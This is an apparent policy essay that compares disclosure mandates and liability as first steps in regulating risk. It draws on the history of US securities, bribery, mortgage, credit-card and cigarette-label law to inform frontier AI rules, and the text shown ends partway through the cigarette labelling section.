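# Disclosure First or Liability First: What Environmental, Chemical and Financial Regulation Suggests for Frontier AI Rules

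## Two ways to start regulating a risk

A government that wants to control a dangerous private activity, but does not yet know what rules to write, commonly starts by making firms report what they do or by making them pay for the harm they cause. Both approaches leave the daily running of the business to the firm and require less work from officials than a detailed rulebook would. Over the past century the United States has used one or the other, and often both, to regulate securities, industrial chemicals, hazardous waste and factory emissions. Since 2023 legislators have faced the same choice over the most capable AI systems. The older cases are useful to them mainly as evidence of whether reporting led to binding rules and whether lawsuits helped or got in the way.

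A disclosure mandate makes a firm report or publish information without telling it how to run its business, such as a law requiring a dairy to print the fat content on its milk cartons. A liability regime makes a firm that causes harm pay for it afterwards, as when a dairy has to pay the hospital bill of a customer made ill by its milk. A substantive duty is a binding rule about conduct, such as a ban on selling unpasteurised milk, an emission limit, or a compulsory test or audit. The border between disclosure mandates and substantive duties can be fine. A law that makes a firm publish its safety plan is a disclosure mandate, even if the plan is poor, but a law that makes the firm hire an outsider to audit the plan imposes a substantive duty.

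Liability has two main forms. Under negligence, the dairy pays only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

The most explicit definitions for AI now in force come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, an amount of computing few companies can afford. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, and the heaviest obligations apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident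 must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower computing threshold, 10^25 operations, and uses the broader term "systemic risk".

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

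The standard comparison of liability with direct rules is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which identifies four factors that determine which of the two controls a risk better. Shavell used "regulation" to mean safety standards, which impose substantive duties, so his comparison does not cover disclosure mandates.

One factor is who knows more about the risk. Someone felling a tree knows far better than any official whether it might land on the neighbour's garage, so the law can leave the decision to that person and hold them liable for any damage. Pasteurising milk is different because the safe procedure is easy to find out and a uniform rule loses little. With some environmental and health risks, an agency's epidemiologists may understand the hazard better than the firm does. These examples come from Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal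 Use of Liability and Regulation*, a companion paper with the formal model.

Another factor is whether the firm can pay. A hotel fire, dam collapse or explosion can destroy more than the owner possesses. A firm that cannot pay the full damages is called judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. The next factor is the chance that nobody sues. A person with lung cancer may never learn whether the workplace, medical X-rays or neither caused it, and some harms appear decades later or are spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue. The last factor, administrative cost, favours liability, because courts act only after harm has happened, while inspectors must be paid whether or not it does.

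Shavell thought that societies' choices fit this scheme reasonably well, with courts handling ordinary accidents and rules covering large hazards to health or the environment. He did not present this as a tested result, and in the companion paper he acknowledged that interest groups also influence the outcome. Frontier AI does not clearly belong in either group. Developers know much more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. But a catastrophe could cause more damage than a developer could pay for and could be hard to trace to one model, and both favour rules.

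The two middle factors depend on expected costs. A firm that thinks in averages treats a 10 percent chance of paying $100,000 as a certain cost of $10,000 (Shavell 2002, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*). Extra precautions can cost more than the losses they prevent. In Shavell's example, an accident costs 100. With no care, it happens 15 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10 percent, for a total expected cost of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers the chance only to 8 percent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best for society, though some accidents remain.

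Under strict liability a firm therefore picks its level of precaution to minimise

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where x is what it spends on precaution, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, q the chance that victims sue, h the harm and y the firm's assets. The last term, the smaller of harm and assets, is where the judgment-proof problem enters. If q is 1 and the firm's assets cover the harm, the firm's sum is the same as society's.

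A precaution that costs $40 million might cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. Expected harm would fall from $100 million to $40 million, a gain of $60 million, so society should want the precaution. A firm that can pay the full $10 billion would save $60 million in expected damages, so it would buy the precaution. A firm worth $5 billion can lose only $5 billion, so its expected damages would fall from $50 million to $20 million. It would save only $30 million and wouldn't buy the precaution. If victims sued only half the time, even the firm that can pay in full would save just $30 million, and it wouldn't buy the precaution either.

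*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that limited assets weaken incentives less under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care avoids liability altogether instead of just facing it less often. If a court would treat the $40 million precaution as reasonable care, the $5 billion firm would buy it, because $40 million is less than the entire $50 million it expects to pay without the precaution.

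| Firm's assets | Chance that victims sue | Saved under strict liability | Saved under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | Certain | $60 million | $100 million |
| $5 billion | Certain | $30 million | $50 million |
| $10 billion or more | One in two | $30 million | $50 million |
| $5 billion | One in two | $15 million | $25 million |

The firm buys the precaution if the saving exceeds $40 million. A negligence rule still works if the firm is only short of assets or only likely to avoid a suit, but it fails if both are true.

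Insurance alone does not close the gap. If the $5 billion firm bought cover for the full $10 billion, half of its premium would pay for losses it would never have borne, so it may reasonably buy less cover or none. A government could make insurance compulsory, but according to Shavell, the effect on safety would depend on whether the insurer can check the firm's precautions. An insurer that can check them will set the premium to reflect them, but otherwise the cover will weaken whatever incentive the firm had left to take precautions.

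The negligence column also generously assumes that the firm knows what a court will count as reasonable care. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) examines what happens when the firm is unsure. Extra care then makes accidents rarer and a finding of negligence after an accident less likely, but the firm may also escape liability for poor care if the court is lenient. Firms tend to take too much care, to be safe, when they are slightly unsure of the legal standard, and too little when they are very unsure. The earlier working-paper version (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) used genetic engineering as its example of great uncertainty, a new technology with little science about accidents and no settled precedent, which describes frontier AI today at least as well.

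*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* recommends combining a minimum safety standard, which stops the worst shortfalls, with liability, which gives firms a reason to exceed the standard. It adds that the minimum should be lower than it would be without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, pointed out that the proof needs one further, mild assumption. American law already combines the two for medicines, where a manufacturer must test a drug before selling it and remains liable for it afterwards.

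Shavell had reached a similar conclusion with a model that had no uncertainty about the legal standard. In his numerical example, each firm could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator who could not tell the firms apart would do best to require each to spend $86.12 on care, which was too much for the safer firms and too little for the more dangerous ones. Liability alone did better than this uniform rule when firms had $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, and also when they had $70,000 and a 65 percent chance. It did worse when they had $60,000 and a 50 percent chance. When regulation and liability were combined, the best minimum fell to $70 in the first case and $76 in the second. It stayed at $86.12 in the third, where liability was too weak to add anything.

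The case for combining liability with safety regulation is stronger when the harm is death or serious injury, because damages never fully make up for such losses. In *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach show that negligence liability alone is then not enough where victims can affect their own exposure to the risk. Most of the harms in California's definition of catastrophic risk involve death or serious injury, though victims of a pandemic or a cyberattack might have little control over their exposure.

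### How a report can change conduct

A disclosure mandate changes what firms do only if somebody uses the information. The best-known account of how this happens is *Full Disclosure* (2007), by the policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. First, users notice the information when they have a choice to make and in a form they can understand. They then act on it, for example by buying another brand or selling their shares. Finally, the firm notices the change and decides that improving is cheaper than losing users. The process fails if any step is missing. For example, users who understand a warning perfectly will change nothing if they have no alternative supplier.

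Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post the letter grade from their last inspection in the window. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had then fallen by about 20 percent. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the case with better data and found that the effect disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California before the grades were introduced, and neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same decline afterwards.

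The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure usually fails. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010) attribute this to the politics that produce the mandates, the incentives of the firms that carry them out and, above all, the limits of the people who are supposed to read the disclosures. For example, Whalen, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, describes 15,000 words of terms that a customer faces before buying a 99-cent song. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

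That claim is too strong as a general rule. One scholar replied, in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, that the pair leave out many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. Their examples also rely heavily on consumers who face a form just before a purchase. Few consumers will read a frontier developer's safety report. Its likely readers are agencies, journalists, researchers, insurers and lawyers, who have the time and training that ordinary customers lack but may have no power to act on what they read.

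The political half of the critique is harder to answer. Disclosure costs the government little and offends few people, so legislators can require it and feel they have dealt with the problem. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urge policymakers to decide which problems need a real regulatory response and then find one that will help. If they are right, a reporting law might delay a substantive duty by making it look unnecessary.

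Reports can also work without any consumer, by changing the factors in Shavell's comparison. They narrow the gap in knowledge between firm and regulator, which makes it easier to write a sensible rule. They can also help a victim show where the harm came from and what the firm knew. In the worked example, under strict liability, the firm that could pay for all the harm declined the precaution when victims sued half the time. If published reports raised that chance to 70 percent, the firm would save $42 million by taking the precaution and would do so, with no new rule on conduct. The reports would not change the decision of the firm worth $5 billion, which saves only $30 million even when a suit is certain because it lacks the assets to pay for all the harm.

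### Reading the historical record

After a reporting law passes, its history can go one of three ways. A ratchet is a step from a disclosure mandate to a substantive duty that the reports, or the body receiving them, helped to bring about. A stall is a mandate that stays in force for many years without such a duty following from it. A reversal is the repeal or narrowing of the mandate, or of a duty that grew out of it. The same industry can go through more than one of these. To tell them apart, one needs answers to six questions:

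1. When did reporting begin?
2. When did the first binding duty come?
3. What event prompted that duty?
4. Did the reports contribute to it?
5. Could victims sue?
6. Did the duty last?

A disclosure law can itself change the answer to the question about lawsuits. Sometimes a higher-level law preempts, or displaces, state laws or lawsuits on the same matter. A disclosure law may also create a safe harbour, which protects firms from liability if they meet a stated condition, such as publishing a report. In either case, the public gains information but may lose part of the deterrent in the table above.

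The hardest question is what the reports contributed. A later law is not by itself evidence of a ratchet. Suppose a town makes its dry cleaners report the solvents they store. Three years later one of the shops burns down, and the council bans the most flammable solvent. The fire may explain the ban entirely, and a neighbouring town with no reporting law might have passed the same ban that month. A council worried enough to demand reports might also have gone further without them.

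Better evidence would show that the reports were used, for example that the council cited them in debate, that it set the ban's threshold from the quantities they listed, or that the office that collected them drafted the ban. A comparison with similar places that had no reporting would also help, though clean comparisons are rare. Political scientists who study policy sequencing, the way early laws can build support for later ones, would add that reports may matter less than the staff and allies a reporting programme acquires. For this reason, the definition of a ratchet includes the body that receives the reports.

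Stalls are just as easy to misread. When twenty years of reporting has not led to a duty, the mandate may have served as a substitute for one, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would suspect. But the reports may also have shown that the risk was too small to need a rule, or shamed firms into changing before anyone wrote one.

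## Securities and consumer lending, 1911 to 2014

American securities law began with a substantive duty and moved to the lighter requirement of disclosure two decades later. In 1911 Kansas passed a law that let the state's bank commissioner stop a company from selling its shares there. The commissioner, J. N. Dolley, wanted to protect Kansans from salesmen who offered stakes in worthless gold mines and paper companies. Such statutes are still called "blue sky laws", after the joke that these stakes had nothing behind them but the blue skies of Kansas. Earlier laws had aimed only at fraud, but the Kansas act also barred any offering whose terms were "unfair, unjust, inequitable or oppressive" or that did not "promise a fair return", according to the Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions' *A Brief History of Securities Regulation*. Officials came to call this power merit review.

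Cheated buyers could already sue, but a judge quoted by the Legal History Blog (2023) pointed out that a lawsuit came only after the loss and could "in no wise act as a preventative". Ress (2023) tells of a farmer who waited months for his promised dividends, then went to New Mexico to look at his investment. He said the land was so high in the hills that it could only be irrigated from the moon. By the time a buyer made such a trip, the seller might well have spent the money and become judgment-proof.

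According to the North Carolina Secretary of State, almost every state asked Kansas for copies of its act, and half of them had a similar one by 1913. The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* attributes Kansas's unusually quick action to a scandal that coincided with a political movement. State judges upheld the Kansas act, but federal judges struck down copies of it elsewhere until the Supreme Court accepted such laws in 1917. The laws still left a large gap, because sellers could mail offers from another state.

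### Why Congress chose disclosure

After the crash of 1929, President Roosevelt's first draft bill came close to applying the Kansas model nationwide. It would have let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cancel an offering if the agency judged the business unsound. A second draft, by Benjamin Cohen, Thomas Corcoran and James Landis, followed English company law and left that judgement to investors. This draft became the Securities Act of 1933.

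The usual explanation is that federal officials did not want to vouch for investments. Sommer (1973), then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market* that merit review would have put the government in the "uncomfortable role" of judging whether an offering was fair or worth buying. The SEC (1969), which took over the Act from the FTC in 1934, had similarly described the law's purpose as informing the public, not shielding it from doubtful ventures.

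Platt (2024) locates the real disclosure regime in the way officials administered the Act. He calls the familiar story, in which the drafters beat both a securities industry that opposed any regulation and New Deal planners who wanted much more, an origin myth. His argument has some merit. The SEC cannot refuse an offering because the shares are a bad buy, but a company that wants to start selling quickly needs the agency to move up the date, and the staff can ask for changes first.

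William O. Douglas, then a law professor and later the SEC's chairman, doubted from the start that disclosure would help the people it was meant for. He wrote that ordinary buyers would get "small comfort from the balance sheets" because they either could not use them or were too eager for a quick profit to care. Merit review survived in the states for several decades alongside the federal law. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's initial public offering because officials thought it too risky. In 1996 Congress preempted the states' merit review for shares listed on the national exchanges, so for the largest companies disclosure displaced the older substantive duty.

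### How section 11 joins a report to a lawsuit

The Securities Act applies both a disclosure mandate and a liability regime to one document, the registration statement. Suppose a dairy company wants to sell a million new shares at $20 each to build a plant. Before selling, it must file a statement that describes its business, finances, managers' pay and planned use of the money, with audited accounts attached. The agency can stop the sale if the statement is incomplete or misleading, but not because the company's prospects are poor.

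Suppose the statement left out that the dairy's largest customer had given notice, and the shares fall to $12 when the news comes out. Under section 11 of the Act, buyers can sue over any untrue statement of a material fact (one important to a reasonable investor), or any omission of such a fact that made the document misleading. They don't have to prove intent to deceive, and most don't have to prove that they read the statement. They can claim the difference between the price they paid and what the shares are worth, here $8 a share or $8 million in all. If the defendants prove that $3 of the fall came from a general slump in the market, the damages drop to $5 million.

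The company is strictly liable, but its directors, the officers who signed, the accountants and the underwriters (the banks that buy the new shares and resell them to the public) have a due-diligence defence. They are not liable if they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. In Shavell's terms, these other defendants are under a form of negligence. The arrangement also eases the judgment-proof problem, because a company that lied to raise money may have none left by the time of the trial, while its underwriters usually have money.

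The defence gave underwriters a reason to check what companies told them. In 1968 a federal court ruled against the directors, underwriters and auditors of BarChris, a bankrupt builder of bowling alleys. The underwriters' lawyers had asked the managers sensible questions but accepted the answers without checking them against the company's contracts and minutes. Checking the records became routine after the ruling. Private firms now inspect every large share offering before it reaches the public, although no statute requires them to.

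*Protecting the Investor* (Douglas, 1934) summarised opponents' predictions that directors and bankers would retire, new capital would dry up and businesses would have to live on bank loans or their own profits. Congress eased section 11 that year. It capped what each underwriter could owe, shortened the time limit for suits and let defendants subtract losses that had other causes. In 1995 Congress eased liability again by creating a safe harbour for companies' forecasts that carry suitable warnings, but it excluded first-time share offerings.

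### Did investors gain?

In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), the economist George Stigler examined whether the 1933 Act had helped investors. He took large new issues of industrial shares from 1923–28 and 1949–55 and followed their prices for five years. He divided each price by the market average to remove general booms and slumps. A share that rose by half while the market doubled would score 75, where 100 means it matched the market.

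| Years after issue | Average, 1923–28 issues | Average, 1949–55 issues | Spread, 1923–28 | Spread, 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 43.7 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 | 43.7 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 65.1 | 38.9 |

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual issues varied around the average. In both periods, buyers of new shares lost about a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. Issues from the later period did better after that, but the difference was statistically significant only in the third and fourth years. Stigler attributed the older shares' poor results to the many issues of 1928, which were soon followed by the Depression. He concluded that the Act had no important effect on the quality of new shares.

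The argument since then has been mostly about the last two columns. New issues had become much less risky, and Stigler thought this was simply because the Act had kept young companies out of the market. Companies less than three years old made 38 of 53 common-stock issues in 1923–27 but only 6 of 26 in 1949–54. His critics Irwin Friend and Edward Herman thought that buyers had better information from the start and therefore met fewer surprises. Seligman (2024) reports that they also corrected errors in his data and found that the later issues did better in all five years. Seligman adds that Stigler did not match shares by how strongly they respond to the market. Seligman also says that Stigler ignored dividends, but Stigler did check a sample, which suggested that dividends favoured the 1920s.

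Two groups of shares a quarter-century apart differ in too many ways to settle this. According to an FTC working paper, both critics and defenders had also ignored mandatory disclosure rules that existed before 1933, so the "before" period was not free of regulation.

George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) had a better design. It examined the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which extended regular reporting to all companies listed on an exchange. Before the Act, 193 companies on the New York Stock Exchange, about 38 percent, had not published their sales, so the new law should have changed more for them than for the rest. Benston found no sign in share prices that investors had benefited. Sommer objected that the study covered only one exchange, one year and one annual form, and that traders usually knew the profit figure weeks before the form arrived. He thought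 the form still mattered, because a company that must soon file a report under threat of liability takes more care with its earlier announcement. Other critics noted that all 193 companies had already disclosed a good deal before the Act, including their net income and balance sheets.

Zhao, Li and Xu took up that last objection in a recent retest, *Does Securities Regulation Matter?* They scored each company's reporting before 1934 on many items together and compared the worst tenth with the best tenth. Between 1932 and 1936, company-specific share-price volatility fell about 10 percent more among the poor reporters. Their shares also became easier to trade, so the drop did not come from a lack of trading. The effect is smaller in raw volatility. The sample also leaves out companies that left or joined the exchange around the time of the Act, so the study cannot test Stigler's suspicion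 that the law excluded risky firms.

The strongest evidence comes from 1964, when Congress extended the same duties to large companies whose shares traded over the counter, outside the exchanges. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared the companies that had the most new reporting to do with similar listed companies that the law did not affect. The affected companies earned abnormal returns of 11.5 to 22.1 percent between the first proposal and the date the law took effect. They gained about 3.5 percent in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Shareholders valued the reports, but some of that gain may have come at insiders' expense, so the study does not show that the economy as a whole gained as much.

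None of these tests measures conduct directly. Sommer, who had practised securities law, wrote that lawyers regularly saw a "house cleaning" effect, where a company dropped a questionable deal with one of its own insiders because the deal would have to appear in a filing. He also recalled that Penn Central, a railway company close to collapse, cancelled a planned bond issue after the underwriters' lawyer insisted on full disclosure. Sommer picked these examples to make his case, but they match the theory that a report changes conduct when somebody with a stake in it is certain to read it.

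### Foreign bribes, 1973 to 1977

In 1973 the Watergate special prosecutor charged several companies with making illegal political donations. The SEC suspected that shareholders should have been told about the donations, and its investigators found secret funds that companies had kept off their books. Some of the money had gone to foreign officials. No American law directly banned those payments, but the SEC could act because a company that falsified its records had probably also misled its investors.

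By May 1976 the SEC had brought fourteen court cases, according to its report *Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976). In one, it alleged that General Tire and Rubber had run a secret fund of up to $3.9 million, partly for payments to foreign officials, and had paid $150,000 to get off the Arab League's boycott list. All fourteen companies accepted court orders against future violations without admitting anything, and thirteen had to set up committees of independent directors to investigate.

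Suing every offender would have taken years, so the SEC invited others to come forward. A company that joined the voluntary disclosure programme had to:

1. have people who had taken no part in the payments investigate at least the previous five years;
2. have its board adopt a policy against such payments and against false records;
3. consider an interim public statement;
4. file a final report and give the SEC's enforcement staff access to the evidence.

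In return, the company got a better chance of avoiding a lawsuit, but the SEC kept its discretion and promised nothing, which made the bargain weaker than a safe harbour. The programme was only partly voluntary, since about 25 further investigations were under way in private and any company might be next.

By April 1976, the SEC had counted 89 companies that had confessed. When the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Finance opened hearings in 1977, its chairman spoke of about 200 companies and more than $300 million. A House report later that year put the number of companies above 400.

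The Ford administration proposed another disclosure mandate, which would have required companies to report foreign payments to the Commerce Department. Jimmy Carter, then running for president, said this would "allow corporations to engage in bribery so long as they report" it, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Three Approaches, One Law*. The SEC wanted a narrow law on company accounts. Senator William Proxmire's bill passed the Senate without opposition but died in the House, where the accounting industry resisted it and time ran out. A similar bill became law after Carter's election, with the House approving the final text by 349 votes to none, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > House > Vote 699*.

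The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 imposes two substantive duties. It forbids companies to bribe foreign officials, and it requires companies with registered shares to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls.

This is about as clear a ratchet as the financial record offers. Members of the U.S. Congress opened hearings by recounting how the prosecutor's discovery led to the SEC's inquiry and then to the companies' own admissions. The SEC, which collected the companies' reports, also wrote the first version of the accounting rules. Yet the original discovery came from a criminal prosecutor, and without Watergate the ordinary filings would probably have gone on hiding the payments. The reports showed that a few scandals were part of a general practice, and they put a dollar figure on it. Most other rich countries, which had no comparable stream of admissions, banned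 foreign bribery only after an international convention of 1997.

An SEC commissioner acknowledged in May 1976 that critics accused the agency of exceeding its powers and using them to set standards of business ethics. Critics made the same charge against its climate rule almost fifty years later. The ban on foreign bribery remains in place, but enforcement has weakened recently. President Trump ordered a pause in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed cases that June under narrower guidelines. Victims of a bribe, such as a competitor that loses a contract, cannot sue under the Act.

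### Enron, WorldCom and the audit of controls

Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in December 2001, and WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted $3.8 billion of false accounting in June 2002. Both had filed all the reports the law required. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act five weeks after WorldCom's admission. The act requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's reports personally, and managers to assess its internal controls each year. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor must also test those controls, and a new board inspects the auditors.

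The reports had mostly failed here, and they contributed much less than in 1977. Enron's filings did describe its dealings with partnerships run by its finance chief, but in footnotes that few readers could follow. The short seller James Chanos, who makes money when share prices fall, told Congress that reading them had made him suspicious about a year before the collapse. At WorldCom, internal auditors found the fraud in records that no outsider saw.

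But the new rules built on earlier work. The 1977 law had already required internal controls, and in 1979 the SEC proposed that managers report publicly on how well theirs worked. Companies objected to the cost, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 1980. It went unused for more than twenty years, until a scandal made it easy to pass. This history fits policy sequencing better than a strict ratchet, because the staff and the draft outlasted the first defeat.

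Both companies were bankrupt, but investors who had bought WorldCom's bonds later recovered about $6 billion through liability claims. Nearly all of it came from the banks that had underwritten the bonds, because investors could sue underwriters under Section 11.

Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies from the audit duty in 2010 and gave newly listed ones up to five years' grace in 2012. The SEC widened the exemption in 2020. The critics have some support on costs, since Zhao and colleagues cite several studies in which lighter rules for newly listed companies raised their value and led more companies to list.

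### Mortgages: from a standard price to ability to repay

Consumer lending rules developed more slowly. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 made lenders state the cost of a loan in dollars and as an annual percentage rate (APR), both calculated by a standard method. Before that, a lender could add $100 of interest to a $1,000 loan, collect the total in twelve monthly payments and call the rate 10 percent. Because the borrower has repaid about half the money by mid-year, the APR is about 18 percent.

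The Act let borrowers sue for minimum damages without proving a loss. Borrowers sued often, frequently over small errors on forms, and in 1980 Congress simplified the forms and cut back those damages. The Act also went beyond disclosure. It gave borrowers three days to cancel some loans secured on their homes. In 1970, after banks had mailed out millions of unsolicited credit cards, Congress amended the Act to ban the practice and limit a customer's loss to $50 when a thief uses the card.

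As disclosure spread, many states' long-standing caps on interest rates fell away. A 1978 Supreme Court decision let national banks charge customers anywhere the rate allowed in the bank's home state, and in 1980 Congress preempted state caps on most first mortgages. This period gives some support to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's suspicion that disclosure takes the place of real rules, but the more immediate cause of the caps' decline was high inflation, which had made many of them unworkable.

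The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made lenders report where they lent, so that the public could see whether they avoided poor or Black neighbourhoods. Its sponsor, Proxmire, who later sponsored the bribery bill, also obtained the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which has regulators grade banks on whether they serve their whole area. Regulators consider the grade when a bank applies to merge or open a branch, and the mortgage reports became a main source for it. In 1989 Congress required lenders to report applicants' race, sex and income as well. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston then used the data, with extra information from lenders, to show that Black and Hispanic applicants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be refused than similar white applicants.

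Congress first limited loan terms directly in 1994, when it passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act (HOEPA) after hearings on lenders who talked elderly and poor homeowners into ruinous loans. For the most expensive mortgages, HOEPA banned most early-repayment penalties and short-term loans that end in one huge payment. It also barred lenders from routinely lending without regard to whether the borrower could repay. A loan fell under HOEPA if its APR exceeded the Treasury rate by more than 10 percentage points, or if its fees passed a set limit. Congress could hardly have written the APR test without the standard method of computing APR in the disclosure law.

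A bright-line trigger is also easy to avoid. Lenders priced most risky loans just under HOEPA's, and the law covered a tiny part of the market. From 2004 lenders had to report which mortgages carried high rates, and the share rose from roughly 15 percent of loans that year to about 26 percent in 2005, according to the Federal Reserve. Regulators could therefore see the boom in expensive lending as it happened. But the reports lacked the credit scores and debts needed to judge whether borrowers could repay. In 2008, after the market had already collapsed, the Federal Reserve used its HOEPA powers to require lenders to check that borrowers could repay higher-priced loans.

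Congress made the duty general in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the rule took effect in January 2014. A lender must now make a reasonable, good-faith judgement, from verified income and debts, that the borrower can repay. If the lender fails to do so, the borrower can sue and can raise the failure as a defence against foreclosure. Lenders get a safe harbour if the loan meets set conditions, such as a term of no more than thirty years and limited fees. Because lenders get this protection for making safer loans, it weakens liability much less than a safe harbour granted only for filing a report. In 2018 Congress widened the protection for smaller banks and exempted many of them from some mortgage reporting.

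### Credit cards: a limit and a notice side by side

The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009, which mainly amended Truth in Lending, is a rare case of one law imposing disclosure requirements and substantive duties at the same time. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the disclosure rules, had spent the preceding years testing clearer card notices on consumers. It found that some practices, such as charging interest on two months' balances at once, confused people however well the notice explained them. In December 2008 it decided to ban several of these practices, and Congress adopted and extended the bans. The disclosure programme thus helped show which practices to ban.

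Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied two parts of the Act in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*. The fee limits restricted late fees and barred banks from charging a customer for going over the credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees beforehand. The repayment notice on monthly statements told customers how long the debt would last if they paid only the minimum, and how much they would have to pay each month to clear it in three years.

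The data covered 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012. Small-business cards served as the comparison group because the Act did not apply to them and banks market and approve them in much the same way as consumer cards. Fees on the two kinds of card moved together before the Act and diverged after it.

| | Fee limits | Repayment notice |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Fees fell by 1.6% of balances a year, or $22.58 per account | The share of accounts paying the three-year amount rose by 0.4 percentage points from 5.3% |
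| Who gained most | Customers with credit scores below 660, about $58 a year each | A small group of accounts |
| Yearly saving for cardholders | $11.9 billion | At most $57 million |

By this estimate the limits saved about 200 times as much as the notice. Banks had warned that they would raise interest rates or lend less to make up the lost fees. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of either, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out that banks recovered up to 61 percent of the lost fees. Such limits save customers money only where competition is imperfect and customers overlook the fee, as seems true of over-limit charges.

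The comparison tests disclosure narrowly, through one notice about slow repayment. The law required banks to display the notice prominently on monthly statements, but many customers who banked online would see it only if they opened a PDF of their statement. Most of the $11.9 billion was a transfer from banks to customers, and the study followed the market for only two years after the change. Still, the notice and the limits applied to the same customers in the same months, and the limits did far more. Disclosure may have worked better in securities mainly because analysts follow share filings, while card statements go to the hurried consumers whom Ben-Shahar and Schneider had in mind.

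### The six questions

The answers for the two fields are these:

| Question | Securities | Consumer lending |
|---|---|---|
| When did reporting begin? | 1933 for new issues, 1934 for listed companies, 1964 for large over-the-counter companies | 1968 for loan terms, 1975 for mortgage lending by area |
| When did the first binding duty come? | 1911 in Kansas, before federal reporting. The first duty to grow out of the reports came in 1977 | A right to cancel some home loans in 1968, card rules in 1970, limits on costly mortgages in 1994 |
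| What event prompted it? | Watergate for the 1977 law, Enron and WorldCom for the 2002 law | Unrequested cards in 1970, abusive home loans in 1994, the mortgage crisis for the repayment rule |
| Did the reports contribute? | Strongly in 1977, weakly in 2002 | Partly: the APR gave HOEPA its trigger, and tests of card notices showed their limits. Mortgage data came without the facts that mattered most |
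| Could victims sue? | Yes over false filings, with underwriters as a second source of money. No over bribery | Yes under Truth in Lending and the repayment rule. No under the mortgage reporting law |
| Did the duty last? | Mostly. Small companies escaped the audit of controls, enforcement against bribery weakened, and Congress preempted much of the states' merit review | Yes, with wider exemptions for smaller banks. A 2024 rule to cut card late fees to $8 fell in court in 2025 |

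## Cigarette and pesticide labels as a defence to lawsuits, 1965 to 2026

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue when a required disclosure is false. Congress also required disclosure from the makers of cigarettes and pesticides, but they used those disclosures as a defence when sick customers sued. A printed warning is evidence that the customer knew the danger. If Congress has also barred states from requiring a different warning, the maker can argue that a state jury may not award damages for failing to give one.

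### The cigarette label

In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General reported that smoking was a serious health hazard. The FTC then wrote a rule that would have required companies to state on every pack and in every advertisement that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Congress asked the agency to wait, and in July 1965 it passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. The act required a milder warning on packs ("Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health") and barred federal and state agencies from requiring any warning in advertisements until July 1969. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, the Supreme Court's main ruling on the label laws, Justice John Paul Stevens (1992) wrote that the act had in effect adopted half of the FTC's rule.

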